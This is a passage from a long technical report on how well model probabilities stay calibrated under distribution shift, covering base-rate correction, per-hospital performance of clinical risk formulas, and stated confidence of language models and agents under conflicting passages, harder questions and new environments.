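Applying the odds correction to the wrong kind of shift can make a calibrated model miscalibrated. The model that states 90% or 50% is perfectly calibrated in B. Its accuracy falls from 70% on the developer's test to 54% in B because the questions are harder, and its stated confidence already reflects that. If an engineer mistakes the drop for a change in base rate and applies the correction, the 90% becomes 82% and the 50% becomes 33%, although the answers are still right 90% and 50% of the time. The expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.16.

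The correction also assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) stresses this limitation. If only 30% of the patients given a 50% probability in the first hospital had the disease, the true risk for such patients in the clinic would be 8%, about half the corrected figure of 17%.

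Real data rarely fit the assumptions exactly. Lu and colleagues tested the correction on five sets of patients with suspected dengue fever. The share who had the disease ranged from 16% to 61% across the sets. They fitted a model to one set, applied it to another, and corrected its predictions using the true disease rate in the second set. The corrected predictions matched the outcomes better than the uncorrected ones in 20 of 28 pairings. Some sets contained only children and others included adults, so the base rate was not the only difference.

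A model can also have the wrong base rate built in before it is moved to a new setting, for example because its developers over-represented a rare disease in the training data. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested a public model that estimates the risk of several heart conditions from an electrocardiogram. For aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, its average stated risk was 40% in a hospital database where 5% of patients had the condition. The error was already present on the model's own test set, where the average stated risk was 34% and 5% of patients had the condition. The researchers multiplied the model's stated odds for each condition by the odds of that condition in the training data, which is the right correction for a model that behaves as if half of all patients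 had it. With a rate of 5%, a stated 40% becomes about 3%. This correction largely removed the error and required no outcomes from the new hospital.

The same arithmetic applies to text. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank that uses a model to sort customers' messages and sends any message below 90% confidence to a human. After an outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten. Suppose the model gives a message a 90% chance of being a balance enquiry and a 10% chance of being a complaint. If those figures were accurate before the outage, and the other kinds of message stayed in the same proportions to one another, the balance enquiry label is now right only 60% of the time. The model's confidence is still 90%, so the message doesn't go to a human.

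Iqbal and colleagues found in their experiments, though, that moderate changes in base rate mattered less than the models' existing miscalibration. They tested three models that choose among options supplied by the user, along with those models' untuned versions and conventionally trained classifiers, on five public datasets. One commercial model, Jev, had a calibration error of 0.279 on hate speech before any shift. Correcting its probabilities for an estimated change in base rate reduced its error under shift by only 1.8 points. Part of the reason may be that errors in opposite directions offset each other. In the bank example, a message labelled a complaint with 90% confidence would now be one 98% of the time, so the model becomes underconfident about complaints and overconfident about everything else.

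### The same words with different answers

The prescription question typed in Leeds and Cardiff was an extreme case of concept shift. We can use a milder case to work out how large the errors must be. Suppose people in two districts ask identical copies of a model, in identical words, "Do I need a permit to build a shed?" The model answers "No". This is right for 90% of those who ask in the first district and 60% in the second, where the rules are stricter. The rest need a permit because their sheds are too big or too close to a boundary, but they don't mention this in their questions.

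Let s be the confidence that the model states. Its errors in the two districts are |s − 0.9| and |s − 0.6|, and by the triangle inequality

|s − 0.9| + |s − 0.6| ≥ |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.3

The errors add up to at least 30 points, so the larger one must be at least 15. A stated confidence of 75% keeps the larger error to that minimum, since it is 15 points too low in one district and 15 too high in the other. In general, if the same answer to the same input is right at rates r₁ and r₂, the larger error is at least half the difference between them. Randomness in the model doesn't remove this limit, because identical copies draw their stated confidence from the same distribution, and the bound then applies to the average errors.

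A developer who calibrates the model on all its users together may not arrive at the compromise. If nine tenths of the people who ask live in the first district, the answer is right for 87% of them all. Stating 87% leaves an error of 3 points in the first district and 27 in the other.

The bound also covers base-rate shift when nothing in the input reveals the base rate. Patients with the same symptoms had a 50% risk in the hospital and a 17% risk in the clinic, so any single stated risk must be off by at least 16 points in one of them. The odds correction avoids this error because someone supplies the local disease rate, so the two copies can state different risks.

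However, the bound applies to one input, and a deployment's calibration is averaged over many. Suppose people ask about fence permits equally often, and the rates are reversed: "No" is right 60% of the time in the first district and 90% in the second. The model states 75% confidence on both questions. Its accuracy in each district is then 75%, so it is perfectly calibrated in both deployments, even though its confidence is off by 15 points on both questions in both districts.

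Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) study predictors of this sort in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*. They explain that under concept shift the best prediction for the same input differs from place to place, so no shared predictor is generally the best one everywhere. One can instead base the prediction on a summary of the input that has the same relationship to the outcome in every place. In the example, the summary "a question about a permit" supports a stable 75%, but only by ignoring the difference between sheds and fences, which people in either district would find useful.

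Wu and colleagues name missing variables as one common cause of concept shift. When that is the cause, adding the missing variable to the input can fix the problem. If the operator adds the user's district, a single model could state 90% for one district and 60% for the other, but only if it knows the local rules and adjusts its confidence to them.

### Why the pooled figures can look perfect

A and B contribute equal numbers of answers, so their pooled accuracy is exactly 70%, which hides the error in each. If A supplied two thirds of the answers, pooled accuracy would be 75%, and the model would look slightly underconfident.

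At any confidence level, the pooled record's error is the average of the deployments' errors, weighted by how many answers each contributes. Overconfidence in some deployments cancels underconfidence in others, so the pooled error can't be larger than the average size of the separate errors, and it can be zero even when all of them are large. A large pooled error therefore proves that at least one deployment is miscalibrated, but good pooled calibration proves very little about any of them. Miscalibration in a small deployment is especially easy to miss, because a deployment that supplies 1% of the answers at some confidence level could be overconfident by 50 points and shift the pooled error by only half a point.

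*Zuse* (2026) presents a decision model for European languages. In tests, the model's pooled calibration error was low, but its error on individual question sources ranged from 0.007 to 0.091, with the highest on a Norwegian quiz. The differences came mainly from the type of task, so the paper advises rechecking calibration for each new task and says that a new language on a familiar task needs less checking. That advice may not extend beyond European languages, since calibration errors on Grimbly's exam questions were much larger in African languages than in English.

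Checking each source separately requires knowing which groups to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method for finding them. It learns a map on which inputs with similar calibration errors lie close together, then averages the signed errors of neighbouring inputs. They tested it on simulated data with three clusters of inputs, where confidence was too high, accurate and too low respectively. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates of the errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. They also applied the method to twelve language models on four benchmarks. Many combinations of model and benchmark had distinct regions of over- and underconfidence, though in others the error was much the same everywhere. If most of a deployment's inputs come from one such region, the model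 will be less well calibrated there than the benchmark's overall figure suggests, even if the inputs don't belong to any recognised category.

### From Ovadia to current models

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large test of calibration under shift. They trained neural networks on images, text and ad-click records, then altered the inputs by increasing amounts. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Blurring a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label, so this is roughly a covariate shift.

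Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method the researchers used. On a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary network had a median expected calibration error of 0.127 across the distorted versions, and at least 0.288 on the worst quarter of them. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number fitted to checked answers, reduced these figures to 0.049 and 0.180. Averaging ten separately trained networks did better, at 0.037 and 0.110. On the advertising data, temperature scaling raised the median error from 0.097 to 0.113. The researchers had fitted it to unaltered inputs, and good calibration on those did not usually carry over to altered ones.

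*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a later study of 180 image models, confirmed that calibration generally declines on shifted images. In some newer designs, however, it declined slowly enough that the loss of accuracy was probably the bigger practical problem. The designs that were best calibrated on ordinary images were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted ones. This is compatible with the earlier result because Ovadia and colleagues mainly compared methods of producing confidence rather than network designs.

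*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration under realistic changes in the data, such as a different medical scanner or region, rather than artificial distortions. The study covered 420 models trained on eight tasks. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both the original and the changed data. But techniques that improved calibration on the changed data often worsened it on the original data, so the best technique may differ between deployments.

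Some recent models become better calibrated under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models with three older ones. On a second set of photographs, collected to resemble the original test set, calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer ones. The newer models were initially underconfident, and shift tends to lower accuracy more than confidence. If a model is underconfident by 9 points and a shift lowers its accuracy by 6 points more than its confidence, it is then underconfident by only 3 points.

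The same arithmetic explains why a correction can make calibration worse. If an engineer had first removed those 9 points of underconfidence, the shift would have left the model overconfident by 6 points. Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA, one of the newer models. On the two most severe levels of distortion, every correction they tried left it with a larger calibration error than no correction. They also tested all six models on four sets of medical images, and the ranking changed. There, convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches, were better calibrated than transformers, whether the design was old or new.

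## How far has calibration differed between hospitals using the same model?

The clearest evidence on identical copies comes from hospitals. Many hospitals use the same published formula to estimate a patient's risk of dying or being readmitted, and later record what happened. The formula has no randomness, search engine or unannounced updates, so it gives the same risk for the same entries in every hospital. If its risks are accurate in one hospital and wrong in another, the difference must come from the patients, their care or how staff record the data.

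These formulas are much simpler than language models, and most of those below combine three to eighteen facts about a patient. They predict a future event rather than the correctness of their own answers. A formula based on age and two diagnoses gives patients who match on all three the same risk in Cameroon as in China. A language model's input may contain clues to where it is running, and its confidence may change with them. The gaps between hospitals are therefore a poor guide to the size of the gaps between a language model's deployments. But the weighted-average argument from the previous section applies to any fixed rule that turns inputs into probabilities, and the hospital results show how well calibrated such a rule remains when real inputs change.

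### Three models at 47 children's hospitals

Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, tested three models that estimate the chance that a child will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. One model is for infants under six months old. The other two are for older children, one for those who had a hospital stay in the previous six months and one for those who did not. Earlier researchers had built the models at one children's hospital, using four to seven facts about each child. Carroll and colleagues fitted the models to that hospital's records for 2016 to 2018, then applied them unchanged to its 2019 discharges and to 835,169 discharges from the same year at 47 other American children's hospitals.

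| Model | Readmitted, original hospital | Readmitted, other 47 | Median AUROC at the 47 (range) | Adequately calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recent stay | 7.2% | 5.9% | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) | 9 of 47 |
| Recent stay | 35.1% | 30.1% | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) | 3 of 47 |
| Young infants | 11.1% | 7.6% | 0.65 (0.53–0.74) | 9 of 47 |

The recent-stay model ranked patients best but was calibrated at the fewest hospitals. Its predicted risks were too low at every risk level at one hospital, too low mainly for high-risk children at another, and too high for high-risk children at a third.

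Discrimination fell more over time than between hospitals. At the original hospital, the three AUROCs fell from 0.76, 0.84 and 0.79 on the 2016–2018 data to 0.65, 0.73 and 0.67 in 2019. The typical new hospital did about as well in 2019 as the original one. Some of the fall over time may be because the earlier figures came from the records that the researchers had used to fit the models.

The calibration counts are less alarming than they sound because they depend on how Carroll and colleagues defined adequate calibration. They tested whether each hospital's calibration slope differed significantly from 1 and its intercept from 0. With thousands of discharges per hospital, such tests can detect very small errors. At a hospital of average size, a gap between average predicted and observed risk becomes statistically significant at about 0.5 percentage points for the no-recent-stay model, 0.8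 points for infants and 1.5 points for the recent-stay model. The difference between an average risk of 5.9% and 6.4% would hardly matter to a doctor deciding whom to telephone after discharge. The recent-stay model may have failed most often partly because readmission is common in that group. A gap of 1.5 points is a twentieth of a 30% risk, so the test detects proportionally smaller errors there than in the other two groups.

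Chance can't explain this many failures, though. If the model were perfectly calibrated everywhere, at most about one hospital in ten would fail either of two tests at the 5% level, so about 42 of the 47 should have passed. The model was therefore miscalibrated at most of these hospitals, but the count of failed tests doesn't show by how much. In the recent-stay group, the median hospital readmitted 29.7% of children, compared with 35.1% at the original hospital. The average prediction would still be right if the model's inputs explained that whole difference, and about 5 points too high if they explained none of it. Errors of several points are therefore plausible.

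### What an average says about the next hospital

Studies of COVID-19 models did measure the size of the errors. In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) tested eight models on hospital patients from 18 countries. One model, developed by Wang and colleagues in Wuhan, uses age, history of high blood pressure and history of heart disease to estimate a patient's risk of death. De Jong's team tested it on 24 groups of patients, some drawn from a single hospital and others from a whole country.

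On average, the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.65, meaning that 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the study estimated this average, was 0.52 to 0.82. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range of the ratio for a new group of patients, was 0.23 to 1.89. The prediction interval matters more to a hospital about to adopt the model. If the model predicts 100 deaths there, the true rate could plausibly correspond to anywhere from 23 to 189 deaths.

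If we assume that the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve, the interval implies about a one in five chance that the next hospital will have more deaths than predicted, even though the model overestimates risk on average. It also implies only about a one in four chance that the next hospital will have between 80 and 125 deaths per 100 predicted. Multiplying every predicted risk by 0.65 would correct the average, but the ratio at the next hospital could still be too high or too low by a factor of almost three.

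Wang and colleagues hadn't published the constant in their formula, so de Jong's team approximated it from a chart. If that constant is wrong, it shifts the predicted risks in the same direction everywhere, which could explain part of the average of 0.65 but not most of the differences between places.

A model with a good average ratio can still be poorly calibrated at a particular hospital. Another Chinese model, by Xie and colleagues, had an average ratio of 0.96, the closest to 1 of all eight, but its prediction interval ran from 0.21 to 4.28.

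In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024) later tested the Wang model on patients in nine low- and middle-income countries: India, Zambia, Zimbabwe and six countries in West or Central Africa. Their data covered 11,338 patients with a median age of 43.

| Wang model | 24 groups, 2022 study | Nine countries, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
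| Average observed-to-expected ratio | 0.65 | 1.32 |
| 95% prediction interval for the ratio | 0.23–1.89 | 0.35–4.99 |
| Average calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Average AUROC | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The model ranked patients equally well in both studies, and its predicted risks were too extreme in both, as the slopes of about a half show. But its average error changed direction. If a health ministry in one of the nine countries had applied the 2022 correction, multiplying every risk by 0.65, the corrected risks would have predicted only about half the deaths that occurred, on average. The 2022 prediction interval would have been a better guide, since it includes 1.32.

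Damen and colleagues suggest that shortages of intensive care and staff might make models from richer countries perform worse in these settings. The Wang model's three inputs don't include such shortages. The team could test only four of the 144 eligible models, mostly because the hospitals' data lacked inputs that the others require.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic Systems to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The published evidence on the model is mostly about discrimination (how well it separates patients with sepsis from those without), so it provides less information about calibration than its reputation might suggest.

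According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis.

The two sets of figures were also based on different definitions. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores for patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. We therefore can't attribute the whole drop to Michigan's patients.

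The 12% would be a calibration error if the alert had given a higher probability of sepsis, but it isn't one by itself. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, point out that the second version's scores, which run from 0 to 100, are not absolute probabilities. A score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis, so calibration can't be checked until someone converts the scores into risks.

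A 2023 comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters, examined why the model worked better at some than at others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. This result was also about discrimination. As the previous section explained, a higher rate of sepsis alone would leave AUROC unchanged, so the patients must have differed in other ways. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from the other symptoms of very sick patients.

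Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that several outside tests had found poor discrimination and poor calibration in the model's first version. Their study compared the two versions at four health systems. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second.

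Each of the four health systems, however, had tuned the second version to its own past patients, so they were not using identical models. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At those settings, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan and 25% at Emory had sepsis. Staff who moved from one system to the other would have to relearn what a score meant, but this difference may be due as much to the tuning as to the patients.

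### EuroSCORE: the same formula in later years and other cities

Calibration can deteriorate over time even if a model stays in the same setting. Heart surgeons use EuroSCORE, first published in 1999, to estimate the risk that a patient will die after an operation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and deaths had fallen to 2.8%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.37.

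The predicted risk rose because the patients changed: for example, they were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Surgeons may have become more willing to operate on such patients as anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed the problem. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports the same pattern in a national series up to 2016. Among patients in their seventies, average predicted risk rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while the death rate fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

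This kind of drift can make poor care look good. Suppose a British hospital in 2011 had patients of average predicted risk, and 5% of them died. That death rate would have been well below the 7.6% that EuroSCORE predicted, but nearly twice the national rate.

The EuroSCORE team recalibrated the model in 2010 to produce EuroSCORE II, and said twelve years later that it needed recalibrating again. Even the newer version's calibration has varied widely between cities. In *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* (2026), Rodríguez-Lima, Garzón-Rodríguez and colleagues applied EuroSCORE II to 1,486 operations in Bogotá. It predicted that 3.1% of patients would die in hospital, but 7.9% did. The calibration slope was 1.04, so the error was close to a constant shift in log-odds, and multiplying every patient's odds by 2.8 would largely remove it. This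 correction would raise a stated risk of 2% to about 5%.

A change in base rate would produce a constant shift, but the shift alone doesn't show what caused it. More than four fifths of the operations were urgent or emergency cases. The hospital is also 2,600 metres above sea level, and Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues say their study can't separate the effect of altitude from those of urgency, the mix of patients and local care.

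Ng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of EuroSCORE II in post–cardiac surgery patients in a tertiary institution*, judged the same formula well calibrated for 4,180 patients in Hong Kong. They relied mainly on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed deaths across groups of patients, and found no significant difference. The Bogotá researchers chose not to judge calibration by this test because its result depends strongly on sample size. It can miss poor calibration when there are few patients, and Carroll's tests could likewise reject a nearly accurate model because there were many. But about 175 patients died in Hong Kong, so the test would almost certainly have detected an error as large as Bogotá's. The difference between the two cities is probably real, although the formula may still have smaller errors in Hong Kong.

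### Why one good test doesn't settle the matter

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no test, however favourable, can establish that a model is valid in general, because patients vary between places, measurements vary, and both change over time.

Patients can differ greatly between hospitals even when the hospitals use the same study entry rules. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres.

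Differences in measurement are harder to notice, because two hospitals can fill in the same box on a form differently. In another study of ovarian tumours, individual clinicians recorded anywhere from roughly 0 to 20% of their patients as using hormonal therapy. Some had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted. A formula that uses this entry would give similar women different risks. A model fitted to careless records can also get worse when the records improve.

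A model can also depend on hospital routines without its developers intending it. Van Calster and colleagues cite a neural network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex and similar characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner type and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The network's performance had come largely from how the hospitals handled suspected fractures, which may differ at another hospital.

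A model's calibration can worsen over time because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 30% risk of death under ordinary care. Doctors respond with extra treatment, and only 15% die. The observed-to-expected ratio is then 0.5, so the model looks badly overconfident because the extra treatment worked. This problem mostly doesn't affect a language model's stated confidence in a factual answer, since what a user does with the answer doesn't change whether it was right.

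Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model and continued monitoring afterwards, because even good results in dozens of varied hospitals would not guarantee good results in the next one. If a large local study produces a calibration curve close to the diagonal, the model's estimated risks were appropriate at least for that place and period. Tests in many places show how much performance varies.

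Their thesis is easy to accept literally, because no finite number of tests can guarantee how a model will perform in a new place. How much it matters in practice depends on how much the results vary between places. The Wang model's prediction interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, which is too wide for a new hospital to reasonably use the model's risk estimates while a local study is still under way. An interval from 0.9 to 1.1 would have been narrow enough.

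## What happens to a language model's stated confidence when its inputs change?

Unlike the entries in a hospital formula, the text that a language model receives often shows that a question is hard or that two documents disagree. If the model always lowered its stated confidence by the right amount in response, it would stay calibrated when its inputs changed, as the rival model with its 90% and 50% labels does in both A and B. Real models adjust only partly, and how far they fall short depends on the model and on what has changed.

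### False documents next to a true one

Many deployments search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into the model's input, next to the user's question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, kept the model and the question the same and changed only the passages. This comes close to a direct test of identical copies with different surroundings. They used four types of passage:

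- a correct passage, which supports the right answer;
- a counterfactual passage, which supports a wrong answer;
- a relevant passage, which is on the topic but doesn't contain enough to answer the question;
- an irrelevant passage, which has nothing to do with the question.

In the baseline condition, the model received only the correct passage. In the other conditions, it also received two passages from one of the other types, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for the experiment. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over four sets of questions and the three possible positions of the correct passage.

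| Passages in the input | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Correct passage and two irrelevant ones | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| Correct passage and two relevant ones | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| Correct passage and two counterfactual ones | 0.491 | 0.494 |

With the counterfactual passages, discrimination fell to chance. Liu and colleagues also compared average confidence on two of the question sets, for the DeepSeek model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the counterfactual passages left average confidence about the same but raised ECE by 0.351 for the DeepSeek model and 0.316 for Llama, so both models must have given many more wrong answers.

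The relevant and irrelevant passages did much less damage, but they raised average confidence even though they contributed nothing to the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models become more confident simply because they have more text to draw on.

One of their examples shows that a model can mention a conflict and still not adjust for it. Llama was asked for the home planet of a character in *The Simpsons*. The correct passage gave Rigel VII, and the two counterfactual ones gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama's output mentioned the conflict, but it chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. Someone with only these three passages could reasonably have stated about 33%. Unlike in the Leeds and Cardiff case, the input contained evidence of a problem, which the model could have used.

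When Llama received counterfactual passages and no correct one, its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.777. Its ECE was 0.258 with only relevant passages and 0.273 with only irrelevant ones. Documents that support a wrong answer therefore harm calibration far more than documents that support no answer. The order of the passages may also matter. On one question set, the DeepSeek model's ECE was 0.395 when the correct passage was the first of three and 0.290 when it was the last.

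Calibration was also poor with passages from an ordinary search of Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues tested four models with two search methods, and average ECE was above 0.4 in all eight combinations. On one set of questions, changing the search method raised the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.473 to 0.566.

Liu and colleagues also found that stated confidence was better calibrated with retrieved passages than without any, so these results don't mean that an operator should turn search off. All the models they tested were small and open, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions had short answers. A leading commercial model might handle conflicting passages much better.

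### Harder questions

In the running example, a single 70% label was too low for easy questions and too high for hard ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 11 real models, using analyses registered in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

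One of the sets, LifeEval, varies difficulty while keeping the subject the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model guesses the person's age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare each stated confidence with a probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome. They could therefore check calibration for each input, the "utopic" level that testers can rarely examine.

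With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. It rose by 46 points when it should have risen by 82. A deployment that received only the hardest of these questions would be overconfident by about 25 points, and one that received only the easiest would be underconfident by about 12.

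Models differ greatly from one another, which these averages don't show. For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty, defined as 1 minus the highest probability any guess could have of being correct. The slope would be 1 for a model that always made the best guess and stated the same confidence regardless of difficulty, and 0 for a model whose confidence exactly matched the true probability.

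| Model | Average stated confidence | Average true probability | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.053 |

Claude Haiku 3 is close to a real example of the model that always states 70%, except that its confidence averages 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The five reasoning models had an average slope of 0.168, compared with 0.732 for the six ordinary chat models. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Reasoning may not be the only cause, since several of the chat models were also older or smaller.

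Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern to confidence being only a noisy signal of accuracy. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but confidence changes less, so models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. This explanation doesn't require the models to have a motive to exaggerate. The other question sets fit it. Most models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, where they averaged 58.6%, and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well. LifeEval is better evidence, because those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty.

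LifeEval's life tables may have been in the models' training data. Its questions also include the margin, which makes their difficulty unusually easy to detect. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the trend from chat to reasoning models suggests that newer ones would do better on this test.

### Other subjects and languages

Stated confidence can be much better calibrated in one subject than in another. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics and six of them on factual questions. The expected calibration error of stated confidence averaged 0.135 on mathematics and 0.401 on factual questions. The gap may be partly due to a difference in accuracy and partly to the three models tested only on mathematics. It still matters to a user who learned to trust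 stated confidence on mathematics and then asks about history.

The study mainly aimed to replace the stated number with a better one, without using any checked answers. Its method, BASC, has a model answer each of a few hundred questions twice and records whether the two answers agree. It then trains a small predictor to estimate, from the model's internal state after one answer, how likely a second answer is to agree. Finally, it adjusts these estimates with a rule fitted to further pairs of answers. After this setup, the model has to answer each new question only once.

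They then tested BASC on questions that differed from those it was fitted to. For example, they fitted it to mathematics problems in Romance languages and tested it on problems in other languages. Across such shifts among eight languages, BASC had an average ECE of 0.076, compared with 0.175 for stated confidence. When they fitted it to one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another, its ECE was 0.095, about twice the 0.046 it had when fitted to the set it was tested on. On factual questions, the same kind of change raised its ECE from 0.119 to 0.157.

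A simpler version that only corrected token probabilities transferred worse. It more than halved the ECE, to 0.045, on the kind of mathematics it was fitted to, but raised it from 0.101 to 0.140 on the other kind.

All eight languages, including English, Arabic and Indonesian, are widely spoken, so results may be worse for languages like the African ones in Grimbly's study.

Calibration can vary not only by subject and language but also between regions of the data that nobody has labelled. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, whose method for finding such regions was described earlier, compared the calibration error in the worst region with that of the whole benchmark. The worst region's error was at least 0.06 higher in 18 of their 48 combinations of model and benchmark. In those 18 cases, the worst region contained 41% of the test examples on average.

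In one example, Qwen3-8B predicted which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. The overall reliability diagram showed only moderate miscalibration, but the method found one region of strong overconfidence and another of strong underconfidence. The dataset's division into helpfulness and harmlessness did not reveal these regions.

In several model families, the larger models varied more from region to region. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that abilities may improve unevenly as models grow, with confidence matching accuracy in some areas before others. They studied base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and in the chatbot example they used the model's internal probabilities. The confidence that a finished chatbot states may therefore behave differently.

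### Agents at work

An agent is a model that acts over several steps, for instance by running commands and reading the results. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three open coding models in three environments: a Linux command line (Bash), a database (SQL) and Python. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed and, in brackets, the ECE of its corrected token probabilities.

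| Model | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 33.5% (0.112) | 71.3% (0.018) | 51.0% (0.021) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.3% (0.052) | 67.4% (0.028) | 47.3% (0.047) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 22.5% (0.006) | 50.0% (0.042) | 35.6% (0.002) |

The largest model was about six times worse calibrated in Bash than in SQL, but the DeepSeek model was worst calibrated in SQL, so no environment was hardest for every model. Bash had only 200 tasks, compared with about 1,000 in each of the others, so chance accounts for more of the error there. The DeepSeek model's calibration error in Python was only 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.520, so its confidence barely distinguished the tasks that succeeded from those that failed.

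These figures are little evidence of how an agent's confidence would transfer between environments, because Mammen and colleagues corrected the probabilities separately within each one. Signals from inside the models were more informative. For the largest model, a predictor using the internal state at each action had an AUROC of 0.814 in Bash and 0.842 in SQL, compared with 0.627 and 0.624 for the token probabilities.

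Training an agent to do a task doesn't automatically teach it to recognise failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model trained in WebShop, a simulated online shop. When the training rewarded only the task, the AUROC of the agent's confidence was 0.559, with an interval from 0.479 to 0.636 that includes 0.5, the chance level.

It also matters when an agent states its confidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small and leading models on command-line tasks and asks each model for its probability of success before it starts, when it has only the instruction and no access to the computer it will work on. Suppose two identical copies receive the instruction "repair the failing tests", one for a tidy project and the other for a neglected one. Their expected confidence before starting is the same, so the bound from concept shift applies.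 If they would succeed 90% and 40% of the time, at least one copy's expected confidence must be off by at least 25 points. Once they have looked at the files, their inputs differ, so their confidence can differ too.

### What the number tracks

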